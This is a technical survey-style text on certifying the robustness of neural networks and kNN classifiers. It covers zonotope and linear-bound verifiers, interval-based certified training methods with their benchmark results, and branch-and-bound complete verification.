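In a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, each pixel reaches each output along 10,000 paths, but the number of times an input occurs does not determine how much precision interval arithmetic loses. The expression 2x + 3x contains x twice, yet its interval is exact because both terms increase together. A single decision tree can test a feature many times without loss, because the tests only narrow the feature's interval and never add correlated values.

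## Shapes that keep track of correlations

A verifier loses less precision if it records how each computed value depends on the input features. Zonotopes do this with noise symbols, unknown numbers between −1 and 1 that several values can share.

### Affine forms

Each feature gets its own noise symbol eᵢ, and its altered value is xᵢ + εeᵢ. Every value computed later becomes an affine form

a₀ + a₁e₁ + … + aₘeₘ

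with known coefficients. Its range extends |a₁| + … + |aₘ| to either side of a₀. A zonotope is the set of all combinations of values that a list of affine forms can take together, when each symbol has the same value in every form. If no two forms share a symbol, the zonotope is a box. Sharing allows slanted shapes. For example, the pair (½e₁ + ½e₂, ½e₁ − ½e₂) fills a square standing on its corner, which contains exactly the changes to two features that total at most 1.

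To add two affine forms, one adds their coefficients symbol by symbol. Multiplying by a constant scales every coefficient. Because both results are correct for every setting of the symbols, these steps add no over-approximation, as *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) proves. An affine layer consists only of these steps, so a zonotope can pass through any number of affine layers without loss.

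Tracking correlations makes it possible to certify the network with two hidden units that interval bound propagation failed to certify. Its inputs are 1 + 0.1e₁ and 0.1e₂, and its hidden units are 1 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ and 1 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂. When the hidden units are added, e₂ cancels, leaving 2 + 0.2e₁. The exact range of this sum is [1.8, 2.2], which lies above the threshold of 1.7.

When a network has several outputs, the verifier subtracts a rival class's affine form from the correct class's and checks whether the lower bound of the difference is positive, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes. This has the same benefit as merging the last layer, but it also accounts for correlations from all earlier layers.

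A shape's links to the input can matter more than its size. Goubault and Putot give the example of a program that returns y = x + 1 if x is at least 0 and y = x − 1 otherwise, for x in [−1, 1]. Writing x = e₁ and y = e₁ + e₂ gives the correct bounds [−1, 1] for y − x. Another zonotope encloses the pairs (x, y) more tightly, but its symbols have no connection to the program's input, so subtracting the input from y gives [−3, 3].

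The coefficients also help locate a possible counterexample. If a margin has the form 1 + 2e₁ − 3e₂, it is smallest at e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1, so the corresponding altered input is a good candidate. Goubault and Putot choose test cases for numerical programs this way. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a similar operation, which fixes some symbols and leaves the others free.

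### When a ReLU's sign is uncertain

Suppose that the input z of a ReLU has the range [l, u]. If l is positive, ReLU leaves the affine form unchanged, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise the graph of ReLU has a bend inside the range, and no affine form can follow it exactly. DeepZ, the zonotope verifier of Singh and colleagues, encloses the graph between two parallel lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l).

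The output is the line halfway between them, plus a new symbol that covers the gap:

λz + μ + μe_new, where μ = −lu / (2(u − l)).

For z in [−1, 3], λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.375. The term λz preserves the links to the input features, while the new symbol is unrelated to anything before it. Other slopes are also sound, but Singh and colleagues prove that this one gives the smallest-area parallelogram. For the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, DeepZ uses the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u and adds a new symbol whenever l and u differ.

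A zonotope can give looser bounds than a box for a single unit. In the example, the lower line falls to −0.75 at z = −1, so the zonotope's output range is [−0.75, 3], although ReLU is never negative. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 3].

Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with the earlier verifier AI2 and with Fast-Lin, which uses linear bounds. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ proved as many images robust as Fast-Lin did and was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 was slower and much less precise than either. DeepZ took longer at larger radii because more ReLUs had inputs of uncertain sign, and each of these added a symbol. On the largest network, which had 88,500 hidden units and had gone through certified training, DeepZ proved 97% of 100 test images robust at a radius of 0.1, averaging 133 seconds per image.

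### Linear bounds traced back to the input

CROWN and DeepPoly bound each ReLU with a lower and an upper line, which need not be parallel. They start from the quantity being bounded and work backwards, rewriting it in terms of earlier layers until it depends directly on the input.

Let the margin be w·h + c, where h = ReLU(z), z = Wx′ + b and x′ is the altered input. For each unit j with an uncertain sign,

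αⱼzⱼ ≤ hⱼ ≤ λⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ),

where λⱼ = uⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ) and αⱼ may be any number from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the margin then takes four steps.

1. Replace hⱼ with its lower line if wⱼ is positive and with its upper line if wⱼ is negative. This gives v·z + c′, where vⱼ is wⱼαⱼ or wⱼλⱼ and c′ includes the constants from the upper lines. For units with a certain sign, vⱼ is wⱼ or 0.
2. Substitute Wx′ + b for z. The bound becomes a·x′ + d, where a = vW and d = v·b + c′.
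3. In a deeper network, x′ is the output of an earlier ReLU layer, so repeat the first two steps until the bound depends on the network's input.
4. Take the minimum over the box, which is a·x − ε‖a‖₁ + d for the unaltered input x.

IBP takes absolute values at every layer. Here they appear once, in ‖a‖₁, after paths with opposite signs have had the chance to cancel.

The usual rule in CROWN and DeepPoly sets αⱼ to 1 if uⱼ is larger than −lⱼ, and to 0 otherwise. Setting αⱼ = λⱼ makes the two lines parallel, as in DeepZ. Neither choice is always better. Take the margin from the first section, 0.5 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) for s in [−2, 2]. The lower line for the first ReLU is α(s + 1), and the upper line for the second is 0.5(s + 2). The bound simplifies to

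(α − 0.5)(s + 1).

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
| --- | --- |
| Interval bound propagation | −1.5 |
| Linear bounds with α = 1, the usual rule | −0.5 |
| Zonotope, or linear bounds with α = 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Linear bounds with α = 0.5, the best slope | 0 |
| True minimum | 0.5 |

The bound is 0 at s = −1 for every slope, so this method cannot certify the network. Complete verifiers handle such cases by splitting the region and bounding each part separately.

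The additional precision takes much more computation. The lines for a layer require the bounds lⱼ and uⱼ of its units, so CROWN and DeepPoly run a backward pass for every layer. For a network with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 units, IBP takes about 20 million multiplications, while backward bounds take about 90 billion. Zonotopes take between 9 and 45 billion, depending on how many ReLUs have uncertain signs. The computation for IBP grows with the number of layers times the square of the width, while the computation for full backward bounds grows with the square of the number of layers times the cube of the width. A variant called CROWN-IBP reduces the computation by taking the hidden bounds from IBP and running one backward pass from the outputs.

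Running times can differ less than these counts. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that DeepPoly was 8.08 times slower than DeepZ and 9.54 times slower than boxes on one MNIST network. DeepZ therefore took 18% longer than boxes. The test used 750,000 queries from CoVerD, a verifier for attacks on a few pixels. Only some pixels vary in each query, so the zonotopes start with few symbols, which probably explains the small difference.

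### Affine and doubleton arithmetic

In 2024, Krukowski and colleagues compared IBP with affine arithmetic, which is the calculation with affine forms described above, and with doubleton arithmetic, a technique from the study of differential equations. A doubleton is a set of the form

x + Cr + Qq,

where r and q range over boxes. The term Cr records the linear dependence on the input, and Qq collects the errors from nonlinear steps. Affine arithmetic adds a symbol for each uncertain ReLU, whereas a doubleton re-expresses all its errors in a new coordinate system after each layer. This keeps the number of error terms down, but the matrix calculations grow with the cube of the layer width.

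Krukowski and colleagues chose points near the boundary between classes and measured the widest interval among the output probabilities. They compared its width with the spread of outputs from 1,000 randomly altered inputs. IBP often returned a width of 1, meaning the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Affine and doubleton arithmetic gave nearly identical widths, much closer to the sampled spread. Their advantage over IBP shrank for networks trained with IBP, especially at larger training radii. Doubletons were slower by orders of magnitude on large networks, and took unacceptably long even on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

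These experiments measured widths, so we cannot tell from them how many more images affine arithmetic could certify. They also left out DeepZ and CROWN. The ReLU rule that Krukowski and colleagues recommend differs from DeepZ's in that its slope works out to λ² instead of λ. This keeps the lower end of the output closer to zero but multiplies the new symbol's coefficient by 1 + λ. Krukowski and colleagues also describe their approach as the first to deal with rounding errors, but DeepZ had already done so in 2018.

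Xie and Alanwar later compared boxes and zonotopes on recurrent networks. In their trained LSTM and GRU models, boxes grew to their maximum width after a few dozen tokens. Zonotopes gave useful bounds over longer stretches of text, and these stretches lengthened as more noise symbols were allowed.

### Distances as affine forms

NAVe can also compute the distances for kNN as affine forms. Suppose the input is 0 with a radius of 1, so its altered value is e, where e is in [−1, 1], and the stored points are −2 and −3. The distances are 2 + e and 3 + e. Their ranges, [1, 3] and [2, 4], overlap, so the interval test fails. Subtracting the forms gives (3 + e) − (2 + e) = 1, which proves that −2 is always nearer.

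According to the 2024 paper on NAVe, octagons and even convex polyhedra would fail on such an example. That is true if the verifier reduces each distance to its own range before comparing them. But a polyhedron or an octagon that represents the input and both distances together can record that the distances always differ by 1.

The paper's formula for the input also mistakenly centres the zonotope for feature i at xᵢ/2 instead of xᵢ. For xᵢ = 2 and a radius of 1, the printed formula covers [0, 2] instead of [1, 3].

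For a stored value yᵢ, the difference is g + εe, where g = xᵢ − yᵢ. If |g| is at least ε, the difference never changes sign and its absolute value is exact. Otherwise the graph of |g + εe| is a V, and NAVe encloses it between two parallel lines. The upper line, ε + ge, joins the two ends of the V, and the lower line, g²/ε + ge, passes through its tip. The absolute value becomes

½(ε + g²/ε) + ge + ½(ε − g²/ε)e_new.

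With g = 0.5 and ε = 1, this is 0.625 + 0.5e + 0.375e_new. NAVe's designers derived the rule because they knew of no published one for zonotopes, but substituting DeepZ's ReLU rule into the identity |z| = 2·ReLU(z) − z gives the same result.

For the Manhattan distance, a zonotope comparison of two stored points is exact if every feature of both points differs from the input's by at least ε. Zonotopes then recover all the precision that the interval test loses.

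These shapes do not always help when a feature of the input is less than ε from the same feature of a training point. In the earlier example with input (2, 4) and k = 2, the red point (8, 4) is always 1 nearer than the green point (9, 4). Both distances contain the term |e₂| from the second feature, but each calculation replaces it with ½ plus half of a different new symbol. The distances become 6.5 − e₁ + ½e₃ and 7.5 − e₁ + ½e₄, and their difference can fall to 0. The dominance test fails because it requires a strictly positive difference.

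### Squares, and a case where intervals win

The Euclidean distance needs squares:

(g + εe)² = g² + 2gεe + ε²e².

An affine form cannot contain e², so NAVe replaces it with a term that uses a new symbol, t. A sound replacement is ε²t, with t between 0 and 1. The paper's worked example instead turns (2 + e)² into 4.5 + 4e + 0.5t. At e = 0 this is at least 4.5, although the true square is 4.

Intervals can succeed where this approximation fails. Let the stored points be 0 and 4.1, and let the input range over [0, 2]. The squared distances have the ranges [0, 4] and [4.41, 16.81], which do not overlap, so intervals prove that 0 is always nearer. With zonotopes, the input is 1 + e and the squared distances are

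1 + 2e + t₁ and 9.61 − 6.2e + t₂.

The difference is 8.61 − 8.2e + t₂ − t₁, which falls to −0.59 at e = 1, t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0. But t₁ and t₂ both stand for e², so they are always equal, and the true difference never falls below 0.41.

The same calculation works for any two points. Let G again be the gap between the squared distances from the unaltered input x to the stored points q and p, and let n be the number of features. The point p is nearer throughout the box when G > 2ε‖p − q‖₁, and the zonotope test requires

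G > 2ε‖p − q‖₁ + nε².

The additional term shrinks quickly as the radius falls. The interval test can lose more, but it loses nothing when x lies between p and q in every feature and at least ε from q.

| Input | Nearer point | Farther point | Limit for intervals | Limit for zonotopes | True limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.1 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.05 |

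Both tests are sound, so a verifier can run both and accept a proof from either. Ranzato and Zanella combine the two kinds of bounds in a similar way for support vector machines. On real data, zonotopes usually certify more inputs for kNN than intervals do.

NAVe does not track nonlinear terms exactly because there can be too many of them. But squared distances from a box have only one such term per feature, eᵢ², and its coefficient is ε² in every distance. Using the same symbol for each eᵢ² in every distance would make every comparison of two points exact, so only the vote count could still lose precision.

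Comparing distances symbol by symbol also affects when the search for neighbours can stop. Suppose the altered input is e and the stored points are −2, −3 and 3.2. In order of their lower ends, the distances are 2 + e, 3 + e and 3.2 − e. The first is always smaller than the second, but at e = 1 the third is the smallest. With intervals, once a point is certainly farther than the first k, the verifier can rule out all later points too. This does not hold for zonotopes, so the verifier must use the ranges of the distances to decide when to stop.

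Shared symbols also invalidate the link with data poisoning, although the paper on NAVe extends that link to zonotopes. The certificate based on 2 + e and 3 + e relies on both distances changing together, but an attacker who poisons the data can swap the stored points −2 and −3. Covering this attack would require separate symbols for each stored point, and these would not cancel when the distances are compared.

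## Training networks so that boxes suffice

Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies few inputs on an ordinarily trained network because ordinary training optimises only the network's outputs, and two networks with identical outputs can have very different interval bounds. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss.

The two-unit network that IBP failed to certify shows how this can help. Its hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its output must exceed 1.7 for every input within 0.1 of (1, 0). Suppose training can vary the weights on x₂, written a and −a, starting from a = 1. While both units stay positive, the output is 2x₁ for any a, so ordinary training does not change a. The IBP lower bound is 2 − 0.2(1 + |a|), or 1.6 for a = 1. Training that raises this bound shrinks a. Once a falls below 0.5, IBP certifies the input, and at a = 0 the bound equals the true minimum of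 1.8.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this change by tightness, the true radius of an output divided by its IBP radius. In the example, tightness is 1/(1 + |a|), which rises from 0.5 to 1 as a shrinks to zero. For networks without ReLUs, they prove that tightness at random starting weights falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and that IBP training raises it. In their experiments on ReLU networks, IBP training brought the bounds close to exact, while training methods without IBP hardly changed tightness.

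### The loss and its schedule

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If mᵢ is the margin against rival class i, the loss on one example is

ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

with the sum running over all rivals. Certified training replaces every margin with its lower bound over the box. Since the loss falls as margins rise, the result is at least as large as the loss on any altered input. With a single rival, a margin of 3 and a lower bound of −1, the clean loss is 0.05 and the certified loss is 1.31. The classifier is already right about this example, so nearly all the pressure to change the weights comes from the bound.

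Gowal and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two,

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss),

and change both κ and ε during training. They start with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and lower it slowly to 1/2. They also start with ε = 0, where the box is a single point and the two losses are equal, and raise it slowly to the target. Without the gradual increase in ε, training was unstable. The final radius can exceed the one used for testing: their best MNIST network for a radius of 0.1 had trained at 0.2.

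Later versions kept this outline. According to Kaulen and colleagues, training now begins with a few passes through the data on the clean loss alone. The radius then grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. Small initial weights keep the first bounds from exploding, and an added penalty term stabilises the early stages. Together, these two changes allow a shorter ramp.

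Some training images are much harder to certify than others, but a shared radius is the same for all of them. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, instead search for the largest radius at which IBP certifies each image, and compute the certified loss at that radius. The search usually takes two to four steps. Among CIFAR-10 networks with 75% clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images labelled correctly), the method doubled the average certified radius, from 9% to 18% of the maximum allowed.

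### What tight bounds cost

The first results showed how far a network can adapt to boxes. Gowal and colleagues computed the certified accuracy of each of their IBP-trained networks twice, once with IBP and once with a much slower, nearly exact solver.

| Test set and radius | Certified by IBP | Certified by the slower solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |
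| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |

These figures are from 2018 and later methods have improved on them, but the small gaps in the first two rows were surprising given how poorly boxes had performed on ordinary networks.

IBP training reduced clean accuracy. On downscaled ImageNet images, an ordinarily trained network classified 51% correctly, while the IBP-trained network classified 16% correctly and was provably robust on 6%.

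IBP is exact for two linear layers only if all paths from a given feature to a given output have the same sign, and Mao and colleagues use this condition to explain part of this loss. Assume that no weight is zero. If a hidden unit's weights to the outputs for "7" and "1" have the same sign, every pixel must move both scores in the same direction, and if they have opposite signs, every pixel must move the scores in opposite directions. The network therefore can't have one pixel that raises both scores and another that raises one and lowers the other. Ten inputs and ten outputs give 100 input-output effects, but only 19 of their signs are independent.

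Real networks do not have to meet the condition fully, and ReLUs loosen it by switching units off. The condition may still help explain why training for tighter bounds makes a network less able to fit the data. Mao and colleagues found that wider networks reached higher certified accuracy, but deeper ones did not.

### Mixing boxes with attacks

Most later methods try to recover clean accuracy by weakening the certified loss. The earlier CROWN-IBP instead tightens it with linear bounds on the margins. During the ramp, training shifts the weight from these bounds to plain IBP bounds. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best final mix of the two depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, the linear bounds should fade out almost completely at 8/255, but keeping more of them works better at 2/255.

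SABR bounds only part of the perturbation region. It runs an attack to find an altered input with a high loss, puts a small box around that point, and passes the box through the network with IBP. The box has radius sε, where s is between 0 and 1, and SABR moves its centre inwards if necessary to keep the whole box inside the region. Suppose a pixel is at 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and s = 0.2. If the attack pushes the pixel to 0.6, the centre moves back to 0.58 and the box covers [0.56, 0.60]. Setting s to 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training, which minimises the loss on attacked inputs.

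MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives it less weight. Its loss is

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on the attacked input).

The first term is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss and the second is a lower bound, so for each example some α between 0 and 1 would give the exact value. In practice α can be very small. In a related method with the same structure, Melis and colleagues tried values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy first rose and then fell sharply.

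Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP minimises a sound bound, because the worst altered input may lie outside SABR's small box and MTL-IBP's weighted sum may fall below the true loss. The certificates are still valid, since a separate verifier produces them after training, but the training method affects which verifier is needed. One MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with CROWN's linear bounds and 63.24% with a complete verifier. At 8/255 the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. At the smaller radius, therefore, boxes alone no longer suffice, and much of these networks' certified accuracy depends on verification that takes much more computation.

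Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a second network that is adversarially trained. Such networks are accurate and withstand attacks well, but verifiers can prove very little about them. De Palma tested one such teacher on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, and a complete verifier certified 1.2% of them. Its student reached 64.4%.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. It compares these values with the student's values on an attacked input and with the student's IBP bounds for the same layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, uses only the teacher's output probabilities. It keeps the IBP term of the MTL-IBP sum but replaces the attack term with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on the attacked input differ from the teacher's on the unaltered one. This may help because the teacher's probabilities set a finite target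 for each margin, whereas the usual loss keeps falling however large the margins grow.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

CROWN and DeepZ certify far more than IBP on an ordinary network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether this advantage carries over to training. They trained the same networks with five kinds of bound and certified each network with the bound used to train it. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified images against radius, so a higher number means a tighter bound.

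| Bound | Tightness on an ordinary network | Certified after training, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified after training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | ran out of memory |

hBox uses interval bounds for ReLUs of uncertain sign and exact linear relations everywhere else. It is provably tighter than IBP, so for any fixed network it certifies every input that IBP does. The best possible weights for hBox must therefore certify at least as many inputs as the best weights for IBP. That hBox does worse after training means that training fails to find those weights.

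Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. One is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x lies in [−1, 1] and the single weight w is between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1, and IBP computes it exactly. When w is at or below 0, CROWN's usual rule sets the lower line to zero, which gives the correct bound of 1. When w is just above 0, the rule uses the line x + w instead, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. Gradient descent relies on the slope of the bound with respect to w, and the slopes on either side of 0 don't reflect this drop.

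The other reason is sensitivity. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l) for a ReLU with input range [l, u], where both l and u depend on the weights, and each further layer combines many such fractions. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by the highest power that can appear in the formula for a bound as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. For IBP that power is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear. For DeepZ with three hidden layers of 100 units, it can reach 18 million in the worst case. Bounds with such high powers can have many local minima in which training gets stuck.

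hBox and both CROWN variants have jumps, DeepZ and both CROWN variants are highly sensitive, and IBP has neither problem. With only five methods that differ in other ways too, the match could be a coincidence. A further experiment is more convincing because it changes one property at a time. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately widened the IBP bounds before every ReLU, either by a constant or by an amount that jumped up and down between zero and that constant. The jumping versions were always tighter than the constant one. With a constant of 2, the constant version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. The version with the fewest jumps reached 78.3%, but with 300 times as many jumps the figure fell to 24.9%, and with 1,000 times as many to 11.3%, which is about what a network would score by labelling every digit "1".

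Jovanović and colleagues tried many variants of the tighter bounds, but removing the jumps often loosened the bounds or introduced other jumps, and no variant beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the bounds unchanged and smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. Both of its methods for estimating this average improved training with tight bounds, which supports the view that the difficulty with these bounds lies in the optimisation.

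Mao and colleagues study how IBP training changes a network when it succeeds. SABR and similar methods increase tightness less than plain IBP training does, but they produce better networks. Mao and colleagues conclude that a network can be robust without very tight IBP bounds, and they caution against treating tightness as the goal.

The puzzle is also weaker at small radii. In the 2018 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, a method with tighter bounds beat IBP only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and CROWN-IBP benefits from keeping its linear bounds in that same setting. This is probably because a small box leaves fewer ReLUs with an uncertain sign, and only those ReLUs cause jumps and steep fractions.

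### Current results

Every certified training method has settings that control the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified accuracy. A paper that reports only one setting per method can therefore make an old method look worse than it is. For example, Nurlanov and colleagues found in 2023 that plain IBP with a well-chosen κ matched SABR when both used IBP for verification.

Kaulen and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves in 2026. For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 training runs each. They dropped a setting if another did better on one measure and at least as well on the other, then evaluated some of the remaining settings with a complete verifier. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. For the first four methods, it shows the setting with the highest certified accuracy among those they list. The last two rows give De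 Palma's figures and those of Melis and colleagues, each for their own method. All the networks share the same basic seven-layer design.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 98.52 / 94.00 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94 / 93.25 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
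| SABR | 98.75 / 93.55 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | – | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

Newer methods have made little progress at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP certifies no more images than plain IBP. Its clean accuracy is 3.2 points higher, a smaller gap than the 5.8 points an earlier benchmark had reported. On MNIST, all the methods have nearly the same scores. Newer methods do improve on IBP at small radii. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is nine points higher than IBP's, a larger gain than earlier papers had reported.

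Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the state of the art on Tiny ImageNet, with 28.19% certified, but the older MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% after the longer search. When they ran CC-Dist in their own setup on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they got 59.80%, well below De Palma's 64.43%. The two setups used different teachers, and Melis and colleagues accept that further tuning might close the gap.

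The best result at 8/255 comes from a different kind of network, SortNet, whose layers cannot increase the largest difference between two inputs. It certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images with 54.84% clean accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at this radius. The existence theorems for interval-provable networks make it unlikely that the limit is in what ReLU networks can represent, but training may still be unable to find the right weights.

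All these scores are probably somewhat too high. Researchers commonly choose their settings using the same test images on which they report results, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their results would be comparable. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, the curves for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were worse for every method. Holding out images also leaves fewer to train on, which may account for part of the drop.

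### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs with the same settings give different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the data order. All reached about 99.4% clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. A complete verifier tested each network on 100 images at a radius of 0.007. On average it certified 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

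The radius partly explains this wide spread. The average share of images certified fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference in the radius a network can withstand produces a large difference in its share. But the networks did differ, since those that scored well on one half of the MNIST images also scored well on the other half. On photographs of frost on Mars, the spread was smaller, at most 11.8 points, and the two halves agreed much less.

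Le and Cao compare these spreads with the improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, which are at most 9.85 points, and call such results unconvincing. The comparison is unfair to work on certified training, because their ten networks had ordinary training. Networks trained on IBP bounds vary far less. Kaulen and colleagues found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points over three seeds. De Palma trained CC-Dist and the method it builds on six times each, and the 95% confidence intervals for average certified accuracy ranged from ±0.15 to ±0.50 points.

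Even so, half a point decides some rankings in the table. AD-CERT leads plain IBP by 0.49 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which Kaulen and colleagues would not count as a difference. The search behind their own curves trains each setting only once, so a lucky run can put a setting on the curve. When they retrained the chosen settings with other seeds, some were worse than others on both measures.

### What a nearest-neighbour classifier can adjust

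A kNN classifier has no weights to train with a certified loss, but its user still chooses k, the distance function, the scale of each feature and the stored points. Each choice affects which inputs are stable and which of those an interval verifier can certify. The examples below are derived from the definitions.

If k equals the number of stored points, every point votes on every input, and the classifier always returns the most common label. NAVe certifies this classifier at any radius, unless there is a tie for the most common label, so the user must also consider accuracy when choosing k. The user can easily test values of k by running the verifier once for each.

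Scaling a feature changes how much it contributes to every distance. Suppose the input is (0, 0), the stored points are a red one at (1, 2) and a green one at (4, −1), and only the first feature helps predict the label. With k = 1 and the Euclidean distance, the prediction is stable for radii below 1, and the interval test proves this for radii below 0.75. Dropping the second feature raises these limits to 2.5 and 1.5. Such comparisons must keep the perturbation region the same in the original units. Halving a feature's scale while leaving ε unchanged allows the attacker twice as large a change in those units, but multiplying all features and ε by the same number changes nothing.

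*Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) comes closest to certified training. Its method learns a distance that weights features and combinations of features by raising a lower bound on the smallest harmful change. The learned distances reduced both the certified error and the error under attack, but the method limits the Euclidean length of the change, so these results do not carry over directly to boxes. The same idea could work with interval bounds. For k = 1, a suitable quantity to increase would be the lower bound on the distance to the nearest point with another label, minus the upper bound on the distance to the nearest point with the correct label. This difference varies continuously with the feature weights, so gradient descent could be used. No one appears to have trained on NAVe's own bounds in this way, or tested how feature scaling alone affects interval certificates.

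Removing stored points can help too. Suppose there is one feature, with red points at 1 and 2 and green points at 2.4 and 5. For the input 1.5 and k = 1, the interval test succeeds for radii below 0.2. Without the green point at 2.4, it succeeds for radii below 1.5. However, the classifier then labels inputs around 2.4 red, which is a mistake if the removed point was genuine. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2020) removes as few points as possible to leave points with different labels at least a set distance apart. It evaluates the resulting classifiers with attacks, so it does not show how many more inputs an interval verifier would certify.

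A user can also replace the stored points with a smaller set of learned points, called prototypes. Training can adjust their positions much as it adjusts a network's weights, and researchers have both trained and certified classifiers of this kind.

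## Exact certification and its cost

When an interval verifier returns "unknown", a complete verifier can settle whether the classifier is stable. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units for ReLU networks, but it stays polynomial for a kNN classifier with k = 1 and the Euclidean distance.

### Why networks are hard to verify exactly

The NP-completeness of complete verification for ReLU networks rests on a link to logic, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains. Deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true is the standard NP-complete problem, and a network can encode it. Take the formula

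(a or b) and (not a or not b),

which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. Let a and b be inputs that range over [0, 1], with 0 for false and 1 for true, and let the network compute

2 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) − min(a, 1 − a) − min(b, 1 − b).

Each minimum needs only one more ReLU, because min(a, 1 − a) = a − ReLU(2a − 1) on this range. The four subtracted terms are never negative, so the output cannot exceed 2. The two minimum terms are zero only when a and b are each 0 or 1. For such values, each of the other two terms is zero only when its half of the formula is true. The output therefore reaches 2 only at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

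If the classifier assigns one class to outputs below 2 and another class to an output of 2, it is stable over the box exactly when the formula cannot be true. The same construction works for any number of variables and clauses and needs only one hidden layer. An efficient complete verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every satisfiability problem efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible. This result applies to the worst case, and many actual networks are easier to verify.

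### Branch and bound

Leading complete verifiers use branch and bound, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes as repeatedly dividing the problem into easier parts.

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, the region needs no more work.
2. Otherwise, run the network on a promising altered input, such as the one at which the bound is lowest. If the label differs, this input is a counterexample and the search ends.
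3. If not, split the region and repeat the first two steps on each part.

The classifier is stable once the margin has a positive lower bound on every part. For example, the margin 0.5 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s), with s in [−2, 2], has a true minimum of 0.5, but neither interval nor linear bounds could prove the margin positive in one pass. Interval bounds suffice after two splits, the first halving the range of s and the second halving its right half.

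| Part | Lower bound from intervals | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [−2, 2] | −1.5 | Split |
| [−2, 0] | 0.5 | Done |
| [0, 2] | −0.5 | Split |
| [0, 1] | 0.5 | Done |
| [1, 2] | 0.5 | Done |

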